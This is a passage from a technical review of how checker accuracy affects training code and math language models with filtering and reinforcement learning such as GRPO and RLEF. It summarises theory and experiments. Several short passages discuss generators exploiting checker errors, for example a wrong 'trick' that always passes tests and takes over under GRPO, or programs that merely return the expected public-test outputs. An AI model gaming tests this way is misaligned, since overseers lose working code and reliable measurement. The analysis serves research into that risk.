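With a perfect checker, however, the idealised update multiplies the probability of every correct program by the same factor, so Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k never falls, for any k. They also measured trained models that no longer solved some problems at large k, which a later section covers, so real training must differ from the idealised update in ways that affect pass@k.

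### How the gap closes over repeated rounds

Song and colleagues say improvement requires that the generator's outputs vary in quality, that the checker's scores be informative, and that the trained model reproduce the selected outputs faithfully. The last requirement matters because their bound subtracts imitation loss from the gap. They studied the gap mainly with language models that judged mathematical solutions, often ones the models had written themselves, so the checkers were learned and the tasks weren't code.

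The size of the gap depends on the pairing of generator and checker. On GSM8K, with Qwen-2 models labelling solutions correct or incorrect, the 72-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter generator by 24.9 percentage points through selection alone, and its own accuracy by 2.4 points. When the small model judged the large one's solutions, selection lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. A checker that works well for a weak generator can thus have a negative J for a strong one, whose remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

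A common argument for this kind of training is that checking an answer is easier than finding one, but that is of little use if the actual checker can't carry out the check. Song and colleagues tested the argument on four-by-four sudoku, which is easier to check than to solve in the sense of computational complexity. The largest Qwen-2 model, which solved 8.8% of the puzzles, gained 17 points from checking, while the smaller models gained practically nothing. On trivia questions, where recognising the right answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it, no Qwen-2 model gained even one point.

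Song and colleagues also had Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judge their own GSM8K solutions and train on the ones they accepted, over several rounds. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than the gap, but only because they learned to put their answers in the required format.

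A shrinking gap can be a good sign, since the gap also shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. But Song and colleagues suggest that it shrinks because the models settle on wrong answers to some questions and cannot detect the errors. This resembles the case in which the same errors always pass. Their models also received no outside information in any round, whereas a test suite provides expected outputs, which the generator may lack. The rapid stall of self-checking models therefore doesn't show that training on tested programs would stall as quickly.

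### The sign of J in reinforcement learning

GRPO does not train on a fixed set of accepted programs, so its theory describes how the generator changes during training. Gupta and Joshi show that if the checker's errors depend only on whether a program is correct, the average reward is b for a wrong program and b + J for a correct one. Subtracting the group's average reward removes b and leaves J as the difference between correct and wrong programs.

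Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation of motion for GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, makes the difference in advantage between correct and wrong programs J/σ. In its simplest version, with one correct kind of answer and one wrong kind, the share of correct programs changes at the rate

```
rate of change of c  =  η · (J/σ) · c² · (1−c)²
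```

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as c is between 0 and 1. With a positive J, c therefore rises towards 100%. It does not move when J is zero, apart from random drift, and it falls towards zero when J is negative. Rad and colleagues summarise the result for a positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows training down but doesn't change where it ends. The direction in their own coding experiment, which belongs with the other noise experiments in a later section, matched the sign of J.

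The two checkers with a J of 0.3 led to 100% and 26% correct after one round of filtering, but under this equation both eventually lead to 100%. When 20% of programs are correct at the start, training is about 1.8 times as fast with the strict checker, because its rewards have a smaller standard deviation. The lenient checker has the advantage late in training. The share of wrong programs then falls as the inverse square of training time if there are no false negatives, but only as the inverse of training time if there are some.

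This result requires small updates, fresh samples from the current model, a 0/1 reward, a checker whose errors depend only on correctness, and no KL penalty. Rad and colleagues find that with a penalty, training stops short of 100%, and it stops earlier when J is lower. Gupta and Joshi conclude that longer training need not make up for a noisy checker in that case, so noise can affect where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there.

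In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) shows how the penalty produces such a stopping point. The analysis leaves out clipping and assumes the model can represent any distribution over outputs. In each round, the new odds of passing equal the *original* model's odds times a factor that depends on the current pass rate, so the gains do not compound as they do in repeated filtering. With a starting pass rate of 20% and a strong penalty (a weight of 1), the formula gives 75% after one round and settles at about 68%. Mroueh proves that the final pass rate is always higher than the original if the original is above zero. The proof covers only the rate at which programs pass the checker, so it also holds for a checker that accepts incorrect programs.

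Repeated errors could do more damage under GRPO than under filtering. Rad and colleagues show that, in their model of GRPO, the most common correct approach grows at the expense of the others until it is nearly the only one left. The algorithm cannot distinguish a wrong approach that always passes from a correct one, so a wrong approach can take over in the same way. In the earlier example, 20% of the programs were correct, and 8% were wrong but passed. Suppose the correct ones are spread evenly over five approaches at 4% each, while the 8% all use one trick. The trick is then the most common approach that passes, so by the same equations it would take over. The share of correct programs would rise at first and then fall towards zero, whereas perfect filtering would have left it at 71%.

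That is an extrapolation from the equations, for a single problem and without a KL penalty. According to Gupta and Joshi, no such theory yet exists for exploitable errors under GRPO. So far, a positive J before training is known to guarantee a good outcome only if the checker's errors are random.

### Improving without an outside checker

Some models improve by training on their own outputs without tests or an answer key, even though this process adds no information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain this as *sharpening* in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. A model can easily calculate the probability it assigns to a given response, but finding its most probable response can be extremely hard. Training can move probability onto responses that the model already scores highly but seldom generates.

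Greedy decoding, the usual way of generating text, can miss a model's most probable response. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. Three endings are equally likely after A, and only one is possible after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a response with a probability of 20%, although the response that starts with B has a probability of 40%.

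Huang and colleagues call a model sharpened if, on nearly all prompts, it puts nearly all its probability on the response that was most likely under the original model. Once that response has more than half the probability, greedy decoding always finds it. Their simplest method, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, samples N responses to each prompt and trains the model on the most probable one, so the model's own log-probability serves as the checker.

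The guarantee for this method depends on *coverage*, which measures how often the original model already writes its most likely response:

```
coverage coefficient  =  average over prompts of  1 / (probability of the most likely response)
```

If that probability is 1% on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. The hardest prompts dominate the average. If the probability is 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the rest, the coefficient is 501. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the original model and looks up its probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the selected responses comes close to that minimum. The proof that fine-tuning succeeds also requires that the model being trained can represent the distribution of selected responses, which isn't certain for a real network.

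Reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid the coverage requirement. Huang and colleagues analyse a version that samples from the model as it trains and adds a bonus for exploration. The number of samples it needs depends on the structure of the set of possible models rather than on coverage. The GRPO recipes described earlier include no such bonus, so they don't automatically have this advantage.

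For a code checker, the coverage condition is a more formal version of the sampling problem above: rare solutions take many samples to find. A generator trained on its own programs may also improve partly through sharpening, which could happen without any tests. The theory guarantees only that the model will give its most likely responses more often. Whether those responses are correct is an empirical question, but they often are. Huang and colleagues found that choosing the most probable of 50 responses often beat greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks, and a similar rule helped Codex-S on HumanEval.

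### Accurate checkers that teach slowly

A checker can also be a poor teacher even if it makes no mistakes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models, which give each output a score, and defines accuracy as the share of output pairs that the model ranks correctly. Picking the best of N samples depends only on ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If all the outputs that the generator is likely to write get nearly the same score, small changes to the generator barely affect its average reward, and the gradient that training follows is close to zero.

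Razin and colleagues measure this with the variance of the reward over the generator's own outputs. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller multiplies this minimum time by ten. The bound applies to both the true reward and the one used in training. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow in cases where training with one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly is fast. The inaccurate model works faster in these cases because it gives one good output a much higher score than all the rest.

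These theorems assume infinitely small training steps and exactly known gradients. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate reward models also gives every possible output its own adjustable parameter, which no real language model has. To test whether the effect occurs in practice, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on general instructions, using a strong reward model as the "true" reward. They compressed its scores without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with reward models that had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of the Pythia model's own output pairs correctly. The advantage of an inaccurate reward model may not last, since long training with one can lower the true reward.

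The compressed scores harm GRPO less, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small differences again. But with a pass-or-fail test suite, the variance is close to zero when nearly every program fails, and a group of eight failures contains no difference to enlarge. In the equation from Rad and colleagues, with a perfect checker, a problem with a pass rate of 0.1% improves about 4,000 times more slowly than one with a pass rate of 50%. It still improves, but too slowly to detect within any realistic training budget.

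Which checker is best for training therefore depends on the generator. Razin and colleagues also prove a version of this: different reward models work best for different starting models. A test suite that fails everything a weak generator writes can be the right one for a stronger generator, which would learn nothing from an easier suite that it always passes.

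## Experiments that change which programs the model is trained on

Researchers can measure how much a checker contributes to the gain by fine-tuning one copy of a model on programs that passed the check and another on the same number of unchecked programs. The two sets usually differ in other ways too, because filtering removes more programs for hard problems than for easy ones, which changes the mix of problems the model is trained on. In the experiments below, checking the training programs nearly doubled a model's score in one case and lowered it in others.

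### Learning from the teacher and learning from the interpreter

Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, ran this comparison with *programming puzzles*. A puzzle is a Python function f that returns True when it receives a correct answer, and a solution is another function, g, that computes such an answer. Codex generated this example:

```
def f(c: int):
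    return c + 50000 == 174653

def g():
    return 174653 - 50000
```

The Python interpreter checks a solution by running f on the output of g, with a time limit of one second. This check is much more accurate than most test suites because the puzzle defines what counts as correct. It never accepts a wrong solution, and it rejects a correct one only if the program runs too slowly.

The researchers showed Codex some human-written puzzles and prompted it to write new ones. They threw out puzzles with easily guessed answers, had Codex attempt each remaining puzzle 128 times, and kept up to eight correct solutions per puzzle. This gave them a million checked pairs of puzzles and solutions, and they collected another million pairs without checking the solutions. They also built checked sets from the outputs of GPT-Neo, a family of small open models. They then fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter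 GPT-Neo on each set and tested it on 228 human-written puzzles that it had not trained on.

| Fine-tuning data for GPT-Neo 2.7B | pass@100 on the test puzzles |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| 635 checked solutions to human-written puzzles | 10.5% |
| 1 million checked pairs from GPT-Neo 125M | 15.4% |
| 1 million checked pairs from GPT-Neo 1.3B | 18.9% |
| 1 million checked pairs from GPT-Neo 2.7B itself | 20.6% |
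| 1 million unchecked pairs from Codex | 21.5% |
| 1 million checked pairs from Codex | 38.2% |

Haluptzok and colleagues distinguish two kinds of learning from Codex's checked solutions. *Knowledge distillation* gives the small model some of the larger model's knowledge, even when the larger model's solutions are wrong. *Interpreter distillation* gives it the information the interpreter adds by rejecting wrong solutions. Training on the unchecked set raised the score by 14.0 points, and checking added another 16.7. Some of the 14.0 points may come from practice with the puzzle format.

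The checked set also contains shorter puzzles, because Codex failed more often on long ones and the puzzles it failed to solve were left out, so the 16.7 points don't isolate the effect of correctness. A model that starts at 7.5% might learn more from easy puzzles than from hard ones, in which case the 16.7 points overstate the value of checking the solutions.

When GPT-Neo 2.7B trained on its own checked solutions, it did almost as well as when it trained on unchecked solutions from the much larger Codex. This is encouraging for self-training, but the researchers did not train GPT-Neo on its own unchecked solutions, so the result doesn't show how much the checking helped. The gains also flattened quickly, with a large improvement from the 25,000 pairs in the first round and only a small one from the million pairs in the second.

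### ReST-EM's gains on APPS

Singh and colleagues used ReST-EM to train two code generators, PaLM 2-S* and the larger PaLM 2-L, on programs the models had written themselves. On introductory APPS problems that the models had not trained on, accuracy rose by 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S* and 6.4 points for PaLM 2-L.

Most of that gain came in the first round. Test accuracy and the HumanEval score then fell. Accuracy on the training problems was still rising as test accuracy fell, so the researchers suspect overfitting to a small training set. They had about a third as many training problems from APPS as for competition mathematics, where later rounds still helped a little. In mathematics, they also tried generating more samples instead of running extra rounds. One round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, while the normal procedure reached 41% after two rounds and 41.9%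 after three.

The trained PaLM 2-L also had a higher pass@k than the original model at every k tested, with the largest difference usually at k = 1. Training therefore improved single-sample accuracy without worsening results over many samples, at least in that range. But the researchers warn that the trained model's pass@1 may still fall short of its pass@k when k is large.

All these figures compare a trained model with an untrained one. No copy of PaLM 2 was trained on a random selection of its own programs, so an unknown part of the gain may come from practice with the task. In another experiment from the same paper, PaLM 2-L was fine-tuned on about 5,000 mathematics questions, with either one correct human-written solution per question or one correct solution of its own. Its own solutions worked better, possibly because they were closer to what the model would write anyway. Both sets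 were correct, so correctness can't explain the difference, and unchecked programs from the same model might have the same advantage.

### The same generator with few tests and with many

In *GenX*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept the generator and the training problems the same and changed the strength of the tests. APPS has about five tests per problem, so they trained a model to propose more test inputs and ran each one through a known correct solution to get the expected output. These outputs are as reliable as the solution that produced them. This raised the average to about 184 tests per problem.

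They then ran one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on DeepSeek Coder (5.7 billion parameters), once with the original tests and once with the larger set. The larger set left fewer programs to train on, but the model did better at every difficulty level. Pass@1 rose from 20.9% to 21.5% on introductory problems, from 1.7% to 3.2% on interview problems and from 0.6% to 0.8% on competition problems. On introductory problems, pass@10 rose from 36% to 40%.

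These differences are all in the same direction, but they are small. With 100 problems per level and ten samples per problem, a rise of 0.6 points means six more correct programs out of 1,000. The results support the view that false positives in the training data do harm, but they do not measure that harm precisely.

Their full procedure added several more rounds, which brought the training set from one solution per problem to about 20. On introductory APPS problems, pass@1 rose from 20.9% to 23.4%, but pass@10 fell from 40% to 38%, which Wang and colleagues attributed to a lack of variety among the added programs. On HumanEval, both measures rose. The fall on APPS doesn't contradict the ReST-EM result, because the two studies used different baselines. Singh and colleagues compared their trained model with one that had not been fine-tuned on the task, while Wang and colleagues' baseline had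 already been fine-tuned on one solution to each problem.

### How strict a filter should be

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Cohere, is the most detailed study of filters for code. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on different selections of programs. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, wrote the problems, solutions and tests. Most runs combined 70,000 of these synthetic examples with a fixed set of 70,000 public examples of competition code and a small share of examples unrelated to code. The researchers trained each version with three random seeds and averaged the results over six benchmarks, which together cover Python, C++, Java and JavaScript.

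They began with the content of the tests and compared three ways of writing them:

- For *Minimal* tests, the test writer saw only the problem.
- For *Structured* tests, it also saw a candidate solution and the Minimal tests, and had to cover edge cases and logic that those tests missed.
- For *Contrastive* tests, it saw several candidate solutions and had to write tests that at least one of them failed.

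With the amount of data held constant, selecting programs with Structured instead of Minimal tests raised average pass@1 by 3 points. Contrastive tests raised it by another point, to 7 points above the base model. Training on programs that passed the Minimal tests had therefore raised it by about 3 points, so better tests roughly doubled the benefit of fine-tuning.

Requiring programs to pass two tests of the same kind instead of one raised pass@1 by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. Gureja and colleagues had another language model rate the difficulty of the surviving examples and found that each additional test removed a disproportionate share of the hard ones.

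Errors in the tests can produce this pattern. Suppose that a generated test has the right expected output 95% of the time on easy problems and 70% of the time on hard ones, and that correct programs fail only the faulty tests. The table shows the share of correct programs that would survive:

| Rule | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one test | 95% | 70% |
| Pass all of four tests | 81% | 24% |
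| Pass at least three of four | 99% | 65% |

In this made-up example, a strict filter rejects three-quarters of the correct solutions to hard problems, and allowing one failed test recovers more than half of them. In the real experiments, the researchers varied the share of tests that a program had to pass from 0.1 to 1.0. In most languages, thresholds of 0.6 to 0.8 gave better models than a threshold of 1.0.

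Tolerating some failed tests helps only if the tests are good, since it also lets in more wrong programs. On LBPP, a benchmark of fairly difficult problems, reducing the threshold from 1.0 to 0.7 lowered the score by half a point with Minimal tests and raised it by a point with Structured ones.

In a separate experiment, the researchers built one training set with 40% hard and 20% easy problems and another with those shares reversed. Programs in both sets had to pass 60% of their tests. The model trained on the harder set scored 6 points higher, which suggests that the mix of problems matters.

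### An audit of the generated tests

Gureja and colleagues also asked programmers to review the Minimal tests for 300 Python programs, 200 that had passed the tests and 100 that had failed. The reviewers judged the tests correct and complete in 21% of cases, and correct but incomplete in another 53.6%. When junior experts wrote their own tests, 49% of the programs that had failed the generated tests passed the new ones.

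The generated and expert tests had a Cohen's kappa of 0.07, where zero means agreement at the level of chance and one means perfect agreement. If the expert tests are right, this implies that the Minimal tests had a J of roughly 0.1 or less on these programs. The expert tests may have been too demanding in places, because the experts had instructions to cover edge cases and error handling that a problem statement might not mention. Even so, a filter this inaccurate can do little to separate correct programs from wrong ones, which helps explain why improving the tests was effective.

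Two language models selected solutions without running them, and the resulting training data was about as good as the data selected by the Structured tests. Each model's selections overlapped with the tests' selections by only about a third. Training on very different sets of programs can therefore produce similarly good models, so a good final score is weak evidence that the filter picked the correct programs.

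### Passing and failing programs for the same problems

One comparison in the Cohere study comes closest to isolating the effect of correctness. The researchers collected problems for which the teacher had produced both a program that did well on the tests and one that did badly. They built two training sets of 41,000 examples, one from the better programs and one from the worse. The better programs passed 85% of their tests on average, and the worse ones passed 5%. Both sets contained the same problems, so they did not differ in problem difficulty or variety. The model trained on the better programs scored 3 points higher on average.

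This is good evidence that the quality of the programs matters in itself, but the effect on an actual training pipeline is probably smaller. A developer who skips the check gets a mixture of good and bad programs, not only bad ones. If half of the unchecked programs were good and the effect were proportional, the check would add about 1.5 points. The design also leaves out problems that the teacher always or never solves, including many of the hardest ones.

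### Studies in which filtering did not help

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found no such benefit in *OpenThoughts*, a large project on training data for reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the student learns to imitate both the reasoning and the final program. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote a unit test for each Python answer in a pool of 45,000 examples. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 16,000 examples filtered with these tests, and another copy on 16,000 chosen at random. The copy trained on random examples scored higher on all three coding benchmarks, by 2.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems, and by 1.3 and 3.1 points on the other two.

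They also compared other filters on a pool of 63,200 answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote to coding questions. Each filter selected half of the answers. The scores below are averages over three coding benchmarks, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.6 points.

| Answers used for training | Average coding score |
|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 27.4 |
| A random half | 25.1 |
| Half, chosen among answers that a GPT model judged correct | 25.5 |
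| Half, chosen by majority agreement | 26.6 |
| Half, chosen among answers marked as Python code | 27.8 |

Guha and colleagues concluded that filtering wasn't worth the loss of data, because no filter clearly beat training on everything. That is the right comparison for a developer who has already paid for the answers. But measuring the effect of the filter alone requires a comparison with training on the random half, which several filters beat. The best of them looked for Python code but did not test whether it was correct.

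An earlier dataset from the same project excluded wrong solutions, identified by unit tests for code and answer matching for mathematics. Training on the unfiltered version instead raised the average coding score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 21.8 to 24.2, but lowered that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8 to 43.8.

In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Nvidia took 445,618 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written for competition problems from the CodeContests collection. They ran each program on up to 50 tests, and about a third passed. They then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on all the solutions, on only the passing ones, or on an equal number of failing ones.

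| Training set | Number of solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Passing solutions only | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Failing solutions only | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

Comparing all solutions with passing ones gives only weak evidence about filtering, because the full set is nearly three times as large. But the passing and failing sets are the same size, and the model trained on failing solutions scored 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench. On CodeContests the difference was only 0.2 points. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the result to the mix of problems, since the failing solutions came from harder ones. They did not filter their final dataset by execution, and prioritized a wide range of problems over correct solutions.

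### Why the results differ

The main comparisons differ in the teacher, the quality of the tests and the match between problems:

| Study | Teacher and student | Check | Compared with | Same problems? | Effect of choosing programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haluptzok and colleagues | Codex, GPT-Neo 2.7B | Exact | Unchecked programs | No | +16.7 points (pass@100) |
| Gureja and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, Cohere 7B | Model-written tests | Programs that did badly | Yes | +3 points |
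| Guha and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 7B | A model-written test | Unchecked programs | No | −2.5 points (LiveCodeBench) |
| Ahmad and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 14B | Up to 50 benchmark tests | Failing programs | No | −5.3 points (LiveCodeBench) |

The mix of problems alone can explain much of the difference between training on passing programs and training on failing ones. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 programs for easy problems and 1,000 for hard ones, and 90% of the easy-problem programs pass but only 10% of the hard-problem programs do. The passing set then contains 900 programs for easy problems and 100 for hard ones, while the failing set contains 100 for easy problems and 900 for hard ones. In the Cohere experiments, a harder mix raised the score by 6 points and better programs raised it by 3, so a student trained on the failing set could plausibly score higher.

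A cap on the number of programs per problem, as in ReST-EM, reduces this imbalance. It cannot restore problems for which every program failed.

Harder problems don't always make better training data. When Guha and colleagues selected the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult, the average coding score was 27.7, compared with 28.6 for randomly chosen questions. Their question pool already consisted of competition problems and code golf, a game of writing the shortest possible program, so making it harder may have helped less. The explanation from Ahmad and colleagues is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating the comparison with matched problems.

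A weaker student can also learn from a strong teacher's wrong solutions, because a teacher such as DeepSeek-R1 may reason well for thousands of words before making a mistake in the final program. Guha and colleagues showed how much the reasoning contributes by removing the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work. This cut the average length from about 11,600 tokens to 330 and lowered the student's LiveCodeBench score from 40.7% to 19.2%. In the Nvidia experiment, the student trained only on failing solutions scored 52.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size.

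If this is right, failed solutions should become less useful as the student approaches the teacher's level. The reversal between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OpenThoughts models fits that prediction, but two model sizes are too few to establish it. The puzzle experiment fits as well. Its training solutions were short functions without written reasoning, so a model could learn much less from a wrong one.

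Weak tests account for some of the remaining difference. Guha and colleagues used tests from GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and nobody reported how accurate those tests were. If they resembled the Minimal tests that Cohere audited, the filter would have removed correct programs almost as readily as wrong ones while still favouring easy problems. The puzzle checker made no such mistakes, and it produced the largest gain. But weak tests can't explain the Nvidia result, because those programs were run on up to 50 tests from an established benchmark.

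Among the comparisons in the table, only the Cohere study used several training seeds, so differences of two or three points in the other studies could partly reflect chance. Ahmad and colleagues averaged 64 evaluation runs on LiveCodeBench, which reduces measurement noise but does not show how much the score would vary if they retrained the model.

Filtering had a modest effect in these later studies compared with a developer's other choices. Guha and colleagues found that the best source of coding questions beat the worst by 17.2 points on an average of mathematics, code and science benchmarks. Changing the teacher from DeepSeek-R1 to QwQ-32B raised the average coding score from 27.2 to 29.5, even though QwQ-32B is weaker on several of the same benchmarks.

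### Borrowed programs and a filter that runs once

In all four studies in the table, the student learned from programs by another, usually much stronger model, so the results show how useful a checker is for selecting a teacher's work. Checking may matter more when a generator trains on its own programs, because its failed attempts contain no reasoning from a more capable model. The evidence for that case is more limited, however. ReST-EM had no control trained on unchecked programs, and *GenX* compared weak tests with strong ones rather than with none.

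A direct test would sample programs from the generator itself and build two training sets, one of passing programs and one of programs chosen at random from all the samples. Both sets would cover the same problems, with the same number of programs per problem, and the researchers would repeat the training with several seeds. None of these experiments does all of this.

Filtering a fixed dataset also gives the generator no chance to exploit the checker. The false positives in the Cohere data are mistakes that DeepSeek-V3 happened to make and the tests missed. The student imitates them, but its training doesn't reward it for finding more. A test suite that filters data well could therefore still provide poor rewards for reinforcement learning.

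## Experiments that keep the checker and change the training method

The filtering experiments don't show whether reinforcement learning would have improved the model more with the same checker. Researchers test this by giving two training methods the same problems and the same check. If nearly all of the gain comes from the checker's verdicts, the methods should produce similar models. In mathematics they do, when both methods sample from the latest model throughout training. On code, reinforcement learning has sometimes done much better than training on filtered data, but all of that data came from the model as it was before training.

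### Mathematics and counting

Xiong and colleagues worked only on mathematics, with about 860,000 problems and an answer key. In every iteration, the current model wrote four responses to each of 1,024 problems. Their filtering method, RAFT, trained on the correct responses. A second version, RAFT++, added clipping and a correction for samples from a slightly older model, both of which GRPO also uses. The scores are averages over three benchmarks:

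| Method | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

With the same corrections, filtering (RAFT++) came within a point of GRPO on both models. It improved faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed and fell behind. The RAFT++ models' entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, dropped quickly. Xiong and colleagues think this left too little variety for the models to find new solutions, and that training against failures helps preserve that variety.

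They also added parts of GRPO one at a time to a plain policy-gradient method, which gives a reward of +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one. Discarding the problems on which every response was wrong helped the most, while dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards made little difference. Such problems already have no effect on training in GRPO, so much of its advantage over the plain method may come from the choice of problems.

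In that case, filtering should catch up if it trains on the same choice of problems. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested this prediction on a counting task, which is also not code. The model must apply steps such as keeping the multiples of 7 to a range of integers, then give a count, sum or median. The checker compares the model's answer with the exact one.

Chaudhry trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on three sets of problems: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 from the mixed set that the untrained model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. On the first two sets, each method had 19,200 sampled responses. The filtering runs drew all of them from the untrained model, while GRPO sampled from the latest model at each of 300 steps. Chaudhry used three random seeds per combination and tuned only the filtering method, over 27 runs. The untrained model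 solved 67.3% of the 300 test problems.

| Training problems | Filtering | GRPO | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

Filtering barely changed the score, and selecting GRPO's training problems did not improve its results. GRPO's gain came mostly from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29% of these, models from the best filtering runs solved about 30%, and the model trained with GRPO on the mixed set solved 58%. Chaudhry's filtering did not cap the number of responses per problem, and only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses in the mixed set came from hard problems. A cap like the one in ReST-EM might have narrowed the gap between filtering and GRPO.

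Three rounds of filtering, each using samples from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. This estimate is rough because re-evaluating the same model on another machine could change its score by 2.3 points.

Two further GRPO runs help show whether the checker causes the gain. With random rewards, the score fell to 47.7%. With a format reward, given for any explicit answer, right or wrong, it was 63.7%, compared with 78.7% for the matching run that rewarded correct answers. These are single runs, but the differences are large. The scores above use greedy decoding. On randomly sampled responses, the format reward alone raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than any of the single-round filtering runs did, so the filtering runs' gains on that measure may come from formatting.

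GRPO did not help the model solve more problems within 64 attempts. On a sample of 100 test problems, the untrained model solved 98% and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

### RLEF and learning to use test results

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, compared filtering with reinforcement learning on code. The name stands for reinforcement learning with execution feedback, and the method trains a model to revise its programs. The researchers, at Meta, used competition problems from CodeContests, which have both public and private tests. Each training episode goes as follows:

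1. The model writes a program.
2. The software runs it on the public tests. If one fails, the results and error messages go into the prompt and the model tries again, up to three attempts in total.
3. Once a program passes the public tests, or the attempts run out, the software also runs the private tests. The reward is 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. A response without valid code costs 0.2.
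4. PPO updates the model, with a KL penalty.

The private tests guard against programs that merely return the expected outputs of the public tests, which the feedback reveals.

With up to three attempts per problem, RLEF raised the share of test problems that Llama 3.1 70B solved from 27.5% to 40.1%, and the share that Llama 3.1 8B solved from 10.5% to 16.0%. For comparison, Gehring and colleagues collected attempts by the 70B model before RLEF, kept those that ended in a correct program, and fine-tuned both original models on them. The fine-tuned 70B and 8B models solved 27.2% and 10.0%, slightly less than before fine-tuning.

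The models could see public test results at run time in all of these evaluations, so the scores don't measure what they can do without a checker. When the models wrote three independent programs with no feedback between attempts, RLEF raised the larger model's score from 25.9% to 30.3% and lowered the smaller one's from 11.6% to 9.5%. Better use of feedback therefore accounts for all of the smaller model's improvement and most of the larger one's.

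Gehring and colleagues tested whether the trained models used the feedback by replacing it with results from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer errors. Before training, the models had often resubmitted the same program despite the error messages.

Later work has changed how the model is rewarded and where the feedback comes from. *MURPHY* (2025) adapts GRPO to let the model make several attempts, and passes part of the reward for a later success back to the earlier ones. This also mainly improved repairs and changed first attempts little. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) has the model predict what its program would print on each public test instead of running the program. Training starts with real test results because the predictions can be wrong. One baseline in *PreciseCoder* (2026), a study of debugging, is a version of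 GRPO that penalizes the number of changed lines once enough of a group's repairs pass.

### Agent-RLVR and the value of hints

Fixing a bug in a real project requires finding the right files first, unlike solving a competition problem, which takes one short program. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on 817 such bug-fixing tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects. An issue counts as fixed if the model's change passes the project's own tests.

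The untrained model solved an average of 138 training tasks (16.9%) per pass. To get more successes, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write hints for failed attempts. Claude saw the reference fix and the error messages, then suggested a plan and named the files to change. With hints, the model solved 165 tasks. The researchers then trained the model with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes a passing solution more likely relative to a failing one for the same task. The model had no hints at test time.

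| Training | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| Fine-tuning on passing solutions, no hints | 20.8% |
| DPO without hinted solutions | 19.8% |
| DPO with hinted solutions | 22.4% |

Of the 13-point gain, 10.4 points came without guidance, though Da and colleagues call guidance critical. They report standard deviations of about 3.5 points for the trained models, so their ranking isn't reliable. The training data also included solutions written by Claude, so part of the gain may be distillation.

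Across the four comparisons of filtering with a method that also learns from failures, the size of the difference follows how often each method drew new samples:

| Study | Task | Samples for filtering | Samples for the other method | Filtering | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Mathematics | Every iteration | Every iteration | 56.1% | 56.3% (GRPO) |
| Da and colleagues | Repository issues | Before training | Before training | 20.8% | 22.4% (DPO) |
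| Chaudhry | Counting | Before training | Every step | 69.6% | 78.8% (GRPO) |
| Gehring and colleagues | Competition code | Before training | Throughout training | 27.2% | 40.1% (PPO) |

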